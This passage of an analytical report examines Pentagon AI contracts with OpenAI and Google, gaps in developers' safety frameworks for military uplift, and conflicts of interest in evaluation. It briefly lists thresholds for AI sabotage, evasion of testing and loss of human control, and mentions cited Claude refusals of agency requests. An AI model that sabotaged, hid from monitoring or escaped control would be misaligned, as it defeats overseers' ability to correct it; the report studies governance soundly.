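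NSPM-11 went further than the January memorandum. It directs the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national-security bodies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system they depend on, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. These bodies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. NSPM-11 also forbids surveillance, but again only where it is unlawful. On a plain reading, a filter that a developer can tighten on its own initiative gives it the ability to prevent use. The memorandum therefore discourages the one kind of limit that might let a developer notice a breach.

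### OpenAI's February agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after Altman announced the deal, names three "red lines", or uses the company will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. Unusually for a classified deal, it also reproduces the contract's wording on these subjects, which is narrower than the red lines.

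The contract allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The red line has no such condition. The clause forbids nothing where no law, regulation or policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate judgement but does not list specific cases. Similarly, the ban on high-stakes decisions covers only decisions for which the same authorities already require a human decision-maker.

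OpenAI says that later changes to law or Pentagon policy cannot widen the permitted uses, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at signing. The published extract only partly supports this. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to law, regulation and policy without a date. A passage OpenAI did not publish may say explicitly that later versions do not apply.

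The surveillance terms changed within days. The first version stated that any handling of private information would comply with a list of existing authorities, including the Fourth Amendment, and ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. TechYes reported that OpenAI appeared to rely heavily on existing legal limits, whereas Anthropic said it had pushed for a contract that specifically prohibited mass domestic surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including through commercially acquired personal data. This partly closes the gap Amodei described, since the analyst with the Chicago phone records would now be in breach. The word "intentionally" still leaves room for information about Americans that turns up during other work, and the clause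 does not protect foreigners.

OpenAI also says that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence, would need a new agreement to use its services. This may matter more than the wording of the prohibitions, because it keeps the model away from some of the people best placed to misuse it.

To enforce the terms, OpenAI says it will supply the models only through the cloud, run and update its own filters at its "full discretion", and involve security-cleared engineers and safety researchers. It claims that this lets it check independently that nobody crosses the red lines. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract. OpenAI says other developers have reduced their models' guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies, but it offers no evidence for this claim about its competitors. Still, a developer that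 runs the filters itself has a better chance of detecting a breach than one that has only published a rule.

The argument from cloud supply is weaker. OpenAI reasons that a cloud-only model cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because they need a model running on the device, such as a drone. That holds for a drone that must keep flying after losing its radio link. But if CSIS is right that the targeting software is itself the weapon, a model in a data centre could choose the targets and pass them to simpler machines. Protection would then have to come from the filters, the cleared staff and the contract.

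Altman told employees that OpenAI had long held these red lines, which include both of Anthropic's. AP's *What to know about the clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic* reported that it was unclear why the Pentagon had accepted them from OpenAI but not from Anthropic. The conditional wording is plausibly part of the reason, since a limit that repeats existing law adds little constraint on the Pentagon.

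### Google's April agreement

According to reporting so far, Google gave up more control. At the end of April 2026 it amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", Tom's Hardware reported. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes some of the wording, which The Information, a technology news site, obtained. Under that wording, the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets, without "appropriate human oversight and control".

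Google's clause is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it names target selection, but it is weaker in others. It uses the advisory "should not" where OpenAI's contract uses "will not". Its closing condition can also be read as applying to both uses, which would allow mass surveillance with suitable supervision. Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) points out that OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full discretion over its filters.

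Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the company's agreement as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His description fits the reported extracts, but the full contract is not public and may contain more. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military, and it can argue that refusing the terms would have carried serious legal and business risks, according to Fortune.

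A company can also limit its part in warfare by declining to build something. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. A company can enforce such a decision without filters or security-cleared staff, but the decision doesn't limit how a customer uses a general-purpose model it already has.

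### The "unbiased AI" clauses

In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract language for requesting information from developers about their models. MeriTalk reported that the guidance implements an executive order against "woke AI" and requires language models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Contractors may have to provide their acceptable-use policies, model documentation, and a way for users to report outputs that seem to break these principles. Purchasing officials may also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards, depending on the system's risk and intended use.

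Under the clauses, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to written notice of an apparent violation. The Pentagon treats compliance as a material term of the contract, which gives it grounds to act if the contractor doesn't fix the problem. The requirements extend to subcontractors, so they could cover a developer whose model is built into another company's software. However, individual Pentagon offices may tailor the wording, and enforcement may differ between purchases.

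The guidance's request for evaluations and safeguards is the part useful for assessing military uplift. A purchasing official could learn from the answers what a developer has tested and which requests its filters block. But the guidance directs officials to look for political slant, and a developer could comply fully without disclosing how much its model improves a targeting cell's work.

Officials could also use the same process to contest refusals. In a single paragraph of the January memorandum, the Pentagon listed both ideological "tuning" and usage-policy limits as things it wanted removed from its models. If a model declined to help with a strike plan, an official who saw the refusal as ideological could send a notice, and the developer would have 15 business days to defend the refusal as a safety measure.

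## Do developers test for military uplift?

Developers test for only some kinds of military uplift. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all check whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and all except Anthropic have set a threshold for cyberattacks. None of the four has set a threshold for conventional arms, target selection or autonomous weapons.

### What the frameworks track

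Developers make these commitments in safety frameworks, published plans that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta announced the current version of its framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

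| Developer | Version | Capabilities with a threshold | Conventional arms, targeting, autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, known and novel; sabotage by AI systems with goals of their own; automated research | Names weapons development as a field of research, but evaluates only AI research |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | No threshold |
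| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; harmful manipulation; AI research; stealth and awareness of being tested or watched | No threshold |
| Meta | 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyber attack; loss of human control over AI | No threshold |

OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because the framework no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In November it was still using the existing ratings.

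Other Pentagon suppliers have frameworks too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including those of xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. Of the eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, only Oracle and Reflection are missing from the list. This edition predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

Anthropic comes closest to tracking military capability. Its last threshold concerns AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, though, it evaluates models only on AI research. It expects that field to suit the models' current strengths, finds it easier to assess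 than the others, and says faster AI progress could quickly lead to the other dangers.

That is a good argument for watching AI research first. But Anthropic will treat the threshold as met only if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. A model that made missile designers 50% more productive could fall well short of both conditions. Because the threshold concerns research, a model that helped an army plan or choose targets would not meet it either.

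Developers also differ on nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind includes them in its thresholds. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI listed them among its "Research Categories", for which it was still developing threat models and tests. Anthropic and Meta have no nuclear threshold, although Anthropic expected its models to support research on nuclear deterrence at Lawrence Livermore.

### Threat models and paying customers

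The lists are based on threat models, which describe who might cause harm and how. Meta describes its procedure in the most detail. It chooses a catastrophic outcome, works out scenarios that could lead to it, identifies the capabilities a model would need in order to contribute, and designs tests for them. In one scenario, an AI system finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. If a model could substantially contribute to a scenario, Meta will release it only with safeguards that reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

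These scenarios mostly involve malicious outsiders. Google DeepMind defines misuse as "threat actors" using the capabilities of released or stolen models, and its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns actors with low to medium resources. Anthropic starts with people who have roughly an undergraduate scientific education, then considers teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.

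Some threat models do include states. Meta considers both state and non-state actors, and Anthropic's recommendations for the most advanced models mention users backed by "top-tier states". But the developers aim to keep these users from gaining a capability, through refusals, filters, monitoring and better protection of model weights. These measures have no purpose when a developer is being paid to provide the user with that capability.

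In the invented example of army staff planning a brigade's supply move, the model cuts the work per usable plan from 80 hours to 30. A tester applying Meta's procedure would look for a catastrophic outcome, find none, and stop before designing a test. The gain might still matter a great deal to the opposing army.

As a result, a developer can supply a military with a capability that it forbids the public to use, without measuring how much the capability helps either group. OpenAI is the clearest case. It bars ordinary customers from developing weapons, including conventional ones, but supplies its models to the Pentagon for all lawful purposes, with a few conditional limits. Its framework doesn't require it to measure how much the models help either group with conventional weapons or targeting.

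Enforcing a weapons ban depends on somebody noticing a breach, but measuring how much a user would gain from one requires a test. A developer that grants a defence ministry an exception to the ban without having tested the capability does not know how much military help it is releasing.

### Cyber attack

Cyber attack is the main capability that developers test for and armed forces also openly want. The best-documented finding concerns OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI reported that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It based this on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments.

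On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the highest cyber rating in its framework. OpenAI judged that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing every stage. Astra was the first model to receive this rating. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

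OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had gathered more evidence and run additional evaluations since August. A secondary account, *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, lists public benchmarks, private benchmarks and expert assessments. It reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write code that exploits security flaws. A perfect score is strong evidence of skill, but the benchmark is too easy to show how far that skill extends. The conclusion therefore depends more on the private benchmarks and expert assessments, which outsiders are less able to check.

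The Critical rating describes what the model can do, not how much it would help a military cyber unit that already has specialists, tools and a stock of known flaws.

Google DeepMind and Meta define their cyber thresholds in terms closer to uplift. Google DeepMind's threshold requires "sufficient uplift" in high-impact attacks, measured against a baseline without generative AI. Meta compares the cost and time of an attack with what would be possible without frontier AI. Both baselines stay fixed as models improve, which keeps small gains from adding up unnoticed. Anthropic uses a similar baseline for novel chemical and biological weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. It has no cyber threshold, so although it may still run cyber tests, no result by itself triggers a commitment under its policy.

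In response to its finding, OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. Its framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical rating, both during development and before release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI could weigh this drawback because it had tested for the capability. No developer's framework would prompt a similar decision about targeting.

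### Versions built for government

A developer can test and rate a version of a model that few people are allowed to use. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI rated this version Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

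OpenAI also reported that its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity. The model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI gave no baseline for these numbers, so a reader cannot tell how many of the flaws the same researchers would have found with GPT-5.6 Cyber.

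GPT-6 Cyber is for security professionals in general, but the commitments are less clear for versions adapted specifically for government, such as Claude Gov. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months covering all "publicly deployed" models and certain models that it uses internally. A model available only to agencies working on classified networks arguably falls into neither category. Anthropic has said that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but its policy does not clearly require it to publish the results.

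Anthropic may also redact its reports to comply with national-security restrictions or third-party contracts, but it commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with it. The officer therefore has a reason to examine military deals before they go ahead, but the policy does not require the officer to publish an opinion.

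Google DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model if its capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for releasing it. Google's reported agreement with the Pentagon obliges it to help adjust its filters on request, but a version with looser filters and no new capabilities might not trigger a reassessment. Google DeepMind would still have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing a model that had reached a threshold, though it may count a small, private deployment as much less risky than a public one. It may also skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to "a small number of trusted testers", and it does not say whether a defence ministry could qualify.

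Tests of a model's capabilities can still be accurate if the model is later changed to refuse less. Meta typically tests a version without safeguards, so its results should already describe what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Its conclusion about risk, however, depends on the safeguards. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta could not rule out that the model reached its "high" threshold for chemical and biological weapons and for cyber attack. Meta released the model because safeguards brought the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower", and that reasoning no longer applies if a customer receives the model without them.

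Further training raises a different problem because it can add skills that the original model lacked. Meta presumes that a model with "non-material" changes keeps the original's rating, and requires protections at least as strong as the original's. This is sensible for small adjustments, but fine-tuning on a defence ministry's own data, as Anthropic planned to do with its Pentagon prototypes, could be a larger change. The developer would need to test the adapted model to find out.

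### Why developers leave conventional capability out

One possible reason is that states are responsible for their own armed forces. The Pentagon's case against company limits rests on this principle, and a developer could cite it to explain not assessing its customer's gains. But the principle concerns who makes military decisions, and a developer can measure a capability without making those decisions, just as an aircraft manufacturer measures range and payload without choosing where the air force flies. The principle is also of little help if a foreign army steals the model or downloads an open one, because the developer's own government then gets no chance to decide.

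A stronger objection to testing is that some of the necessary knowledge is classified. Meta acknowledges that it will have to work with government officials on some catastrophic risks, because officials have the knowledge needed to assess them properly. The same is true of conventional warfare, but this is a reason to test with officials rather than not test. Google DeepMind tracks risks from nuclear weapons, a subject at least as secret as supply planning. Developers could also run unclassified exercises like the Air Force's, despite their limits.

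Researchers outside the companies sometimes leave out military uses too. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) exclude them from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and give only their "research focus" as the reason. The report, published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, also assesses how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Because it excludes military uses, a country could appear well prepared without any means of testing the AI its army buys.

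The most serious difficulty is that conventional military capability has no obvious level at which it becomes dangerous. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Meta's criteria are similar. Measurability is probably the easiest criterion to meet, since the Air Force has already timed and scored battle planning. Novelty and immediacy are harder to meet because armies already choose targets and move supplies, and a change in the balance of power between two armies may take years to appear.

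Meta's definition of novelty could cover some military uplift, because it includes outcomes that could not happen at the same scale, by the same actor or at the same cost without general-purpose AI. A force that could strike ten times as many targets a day with the same staff might qualify. But the outcome must also be catastrophic, and a developer is unlikely to describe its own customer's success as catastrophic.

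These are stronger reasons for not setting a fixed limit beyond which a developer must withhold a model than for not measuring uplift at all. Anthropic has put numbers on something as vague as a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The treatment of persuasion shows how much discretion developers have. OpenAI moved it out of its framework in 2025 and now relies on measures such as restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. Google DeepMind's current framework includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labels "exploratory" because research on the subject is at an early stage. A developer could do the same for targeting or military planning, and publish results before anyone had agreed how much uplift is too much.

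## How could defence work bias a developer's assessment?

Defence work gives a developer reasons to prefer some test results to others. The developer also chooses what to test, what counts as a worrying score, how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, what to publish and how to respond, so its preferences can affect the outcome without anyone falsifying a number. No public study appears to show that a defence contract has altered a safety evaluation, so the argument rests on incentives, a few documented events and evidence from other industries.

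### What counts as a conflict of interest

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medical ethics. Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, described it as a situation in which a secondary interest, often money, tends to have too much influence on a professional's judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's health or sound research. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes this definition and asks whether companies that pay for medical research will begin to set its agenda.

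The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by a US Institute of Medicine committee in 2009, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence, whether or not that influence has occurred. Saying that Anthropic or Google has a conflict of interest therefore describes its position and does not accuse it of misconduct. Lemmens and Singer (1998), in *Bioethics for clinicians*, likewise see nothing inherently unethical in having one, and think what matters is whether people recognise the conflict and how they handle it.

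When a developer assesses military uplift, its primary interest is judging accurately how much its model adds to military capability and how dangerous that is. Its secondary interests include the contract, good relations with the government and its employees' careers. The committee considers most secondary interests legitimate and objects only when they carry more weight in a decision than the primary one. But it warns that even small gifts may influence people, sometimes without their noticing.

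The committee rejected the argument from doctors and medical researchers that others should judge their work and ignore their conflicts of interest. It did so because many of the people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the harm is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with several defensible answers. A developer might make the same argument about its tests and contracts, but the argument is weaker still for a model such as Claude Gov, because outside researchers cannot repeat its tests.

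Developers can also face what the committee calls a conflict of obligation. A researcher who withholds an accurate finding because an enemy could use it is choosing between two duties, and changing who pays for the research would not resolve that choice.

### Where bias could enter

A developer's assessment starts with choosing which capabilities to test for, and defence work could bias that choice. By January 2026 the usage policy for Anthropic's Pentagon customers allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's safety framework has no threshold for cyber attack. Anthropic may have good reasons for this unrelated to its customers, but an outsider cannot tell from these two facts whether defence work influenced the framework.

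OpenAI's framework left out conventional weapons from the start, in December 2023. The company's published policy still banned military use then, so defence contracts cannot explain the original choice. They could help explain why OpenAI did not revisit it in April 2025, when it was already working with the Pentagon and Anduril.

Thresholds and baselines leave more room for bias. In the invented supply-planning example, the model gave army staff a 2.7-fold gain over their old software but only a 1.1-fold gain over a rival's model. A developer that treats a twofold gain as "material" could judge its own model acceptable by choosing the rival's model as the baseline.

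Testers can also put less effort into getting good results from the model. Suppose they spend two days on prompts and tools instead of two months, so that each attempt takes 30 hours and umpires accept 75% of the plans. Each usable plan then takes 40 hours of work instead of 30. The gain over the old software falls to exactly two times, and the model looks worse than its rival, which needs 33 hours. A developer could honestly report any of these figures and defend the choice.

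Bias could also inflate the uplift estimate. A company has reason to show a defence ministry a large gain and a safety regulator a small one, and it can do both by changing the comparison. A military cyber unit might even read OpenAI's Critical cyber rating for Astra, which led the company to restrict access, as a recommendation. Military uplift is therefore harder to police than an ordinary safety hazard, which the seller always wants to appear small.

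The remaining decisions are what to publish and whether to act. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact its reports for national-security reasons. Google DeepMind may skip its full assessment for a release to a few trusted testers. Using either provision could be reasonable in a given case, but the people applying it may know that a strict reading would delay a customer's access.

### Revenue

The best-known contracts are small for companies of this size. Anthropic put its revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $14 billion in February 2026, when its dispute with the Pentagon reached a crisis. The table compares this with the sums at stake.

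| Sum | Amount | Share of $14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Committed by the Pentagon when it signed the 2025 agreement | $2 million | 0.01% |
| The agreement's ceiling, spread over two years | $100 million a year | 0.7% |
| The whole ceiling | $200 million | 1.4% |
| 2026 revenue from Pentagon work that Anthropic considered at risk | "Hundreds of millions", taken here as $200–900 million | 1.4–6.4% |
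| Invented case: a 10% chance of losing $5 billion of other business | $500 million | 3.6% |

Judged by the contract ceiling alone, revenue gives a developer little reason to bias its assessment. A company is unlikely to distort its safety work for 1.4% of its revenue. The same ceiling is negligible for Google, whose revenue is many times larger.

Anthropic's own estimate is higher. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of expected 2026 revenue depended solely on Pentagon work, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Sales through contractors such as Palantir may account for the difference, since they fall outside the prototype agreement. Anthropic was asking the court to stop the Pentagon's measures, so Rao had a reason to emphasise the losses. Still, his evidence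 suggests that the agreement's ceiling doesn't cover all of Anthropic's Pentagon business.

A company-wide revenue percentage also doesn't show which staff feel the pressure. A government sales team may depend on defence customers to meet most of its targets, even when the company as a whole does not depend on them. Developers may also value the relationship for the future work it could bring, because a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023) and concluded that they found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its cumbersome contracting.

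### Fear of retaliation

A government can also hurt a developer's business with everyone else. After Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems and contracts. Defense Secretary Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

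The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the immediate effects. Three nearly completed deals worth more than $180 million in total collapsed, and other customers shortened their contracts, spent less or moved to competitors. In March, before the court blocked the government's measures, Rao projected a loss of between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars in 2026, depending on how broadly customers read the measures. This projection does not show what Anthropic eventually lost.

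Now suppose that a different developer is deciding whether to publish a finding that the Pentagon will dislike. If publication carries a 10% chance of losing $5 billion in other business, it costs $500 million in expectation:

0.10 × $5 billion = $500 million

A 10% chance of losing $5 billion has an expected cost of $500 million, five times a year's share of the $200 million ceiling. This estimate depends heavily on the probability, which nobody knows. At 2% the expected cost is $100 million, about a year's share of the ceiling, and at 0.5% it is $25 million. Only the risk added by publishing the finding counts. If the developer already runs a 4% risk because of its executives' politics, and publication raises this to 10%, the expected cost of publishing is 6% of $5 billion, or $300 million.

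Winning in court would not necessarily repair the damage. The government did not dispute that Anthropic would be unable to recover its economic losses from the government. A developer can therefore win its case and still be worse off for having published.

Anthropic remained under threat after August, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a second designation under a different statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this statute does not require the Pentagon to show hostile intent. The judges cited Claude's refusals of requests from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would breach its terms. Anthropic asked the full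 appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

This dispute is the closest documented case of a buyer penalising a seller over an assessment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon in an email of 15 January that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". In other words, Anthropic had concluded from training and testing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and it wanted the contract to reflect this.

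The district court found that the government acted against Anthropic mainly because the company had criticised it in public. Other developers could conclude that they may test whatever they like as long as they don't publicise the results, which would bias what they publish more than what they test.

Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors "have never raised" its concerns. Those vendors may have disagreed with Anthropic, or shared its concerns and kept silent. Within days OpenAI claimed to have the same two red lines, so a company's silence in February was poor evidence of what it believed. A buyer with several suppliers can also favour whichever one raises the fewest doubts.

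Several groups have predicted a wider effect. Employees of other AI companies told the district court that the measures threatened to chill "professional debate" about the technology. In October, 17 former national-security officials told the appeals court that no company could keep a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. These predictions are informed, but they come from people who sided with Anthropic, and nobody appears to have measured whether developers have changed their tests or reports. Anthropic itself resisted the pressure and kept both limits.

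### Personal ties

Some people have held positions both in the US military and at AI developers. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four senior technology figures as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. A year earlier Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had directed the National Security Agency until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee.

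Neither appointment shows that anyone influenced a test. The worry is about subtler influences than bribery. The Institute of Medicine's committee counts professional advancement, recognition and favours to colleagues, as well as money, as secondary interests. Rules usually focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, and the committee does not claim that money corrupts more than other interests. A reserve officer might find it uncomfortable to conclude that the army should not have a tool it wants, and a register of payments would not record that discomfort.

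The same ties bring knowledge that a developer needs. A former director of the NSA can judge better than almost anyone else in the company whether a new cyber capability would matter to a state that already has skilled hackers. Barring such a person from the discussion would remove a possible bias, but also much of the information about what those hackers can already do. The conflict is most serious when the person also votes on whether to release a model.

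### Secrecy obligations

Secrecy can distort the public record even if every employee's judgement is sound. Suppose a developer's security-cleared researchers run ten tests of a model's military planning. Eight use unclassified scenarios and give reassuring results, but the two that depend on real intelligence about an adversary give worrying ones. The developer can lawfully publish only the eight, so readers will see only reassuring results.

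Secrecy also limits what the developer knows. According to the district court's August order, Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or directly observe how the Pentagon uses the model. The Pentagon also tested Anthropic's updates extensively before deploying them in June and November 2025. Anthropic therefore depends on what the Pentagon chooses to share from its usage records and test results.

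Anthropic told the court that, apart from the argument over usage limits, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. This suggests that users are satisfied, but an intelligence analyst cannot tell Anthropic whether the model has given the agency an ability that would be dangerous elsewhere. If Anthropic relied on such feedback to update its view of the model's risks, it would learn a good deal about how useful the model is but little about the harm it could cause.

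### Auditors and factories in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on how payment affects an assessor comes from a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Highly polluting plants in the state had been required since 1996 to submit a yearly environmental audit. For the plants in this study, a private firm visited three times a year to measure emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

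Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were therefore presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them and changed the arrangements in four ways:

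- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the original readings matched the repeated ones.

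In the plants that kept the old arrangements, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineering colleges measured the same plants and found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of particle readings in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% in the colleges' measurements. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

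Under the new arrangements, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest auditors.

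Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. The package did not end false reporting. In the reformed group, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

The analogy with AI developers fails in several respects. The Gujarat plants were paying for a favourable report, whereas the Pentagon pays for a model, and there is no public evidence that payment depends on what a safety evaluation finds. A developer also needs accurate tests for its own engineering, while an auditor in Gujarat could lose a client by measuring accurately.

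Pollution in Gujarat was also much easier to measure than military uplift. The law set a limit for each pollutant, and a second team could sample the same chimney or drain, typically within about ten days. Military uplift has no legal limit or standard instrument, and its baseline is often classified. The researchers could prove that auditors were misreporting only because an independent team had repeated the readings, and nobody outside the developer and its customer can do this for a government model variant.

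In one respect a developer's position is worse than that of the Gujarat auditors, because no outside firm carries out the assessment. Evidence from credit rating is a little closer to the developer's situation. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a single rating agency, whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team did. They also cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors, whose ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A developer's safety testers and government sales staff also work for one employer, and the pressure on the testers probably depends on how much the sales staff can influence them.

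### The case for defence work

Defence work may improve a developer's assessments, because a company without military customers has little chance of finding out what an armed force can already do. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, which allowed it to support classified projects. Its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon provided for an exchange of performance data and operational feedback. A developer that refused all such work would avoid the conflict of interest but would have to guess the baseline against which uplift is measured.

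Developers also listen to customers in a way they do not listen to critics. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI persuaded the Pentagon to add a clause on domestic surveillance within days of signing. An essay on the same subject by an outside campaigner might not have changed either contract.

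The customer can also influence the developer. In the same negotiations, Anthropic agreed to give up all but two of its usage restrictions. This may have been a sensible trade, because the others might have blocked harmless work. But the same thing would happen if a customer gradually wore down a supplier's standards, and the emails alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The strongest point in the developers' favour is that nobody has publicly shown that a contract changed a safety evaluation. OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating while the company held Pentagon contracts, and Anthropic risked billions of dollars over two limits. Both facts count against the claim that defence customers dictate results. They are weaker evidence about smaller choices, such as the baseline or the number of days spent on prompting, which leave no public trace. Bias in those choices could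 go unnoticed, as it did in Gujarat, where the auditors' reports looked orderly until the colleges repeated the measurements.

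## What happened when Anthropic kept two limits on military use?

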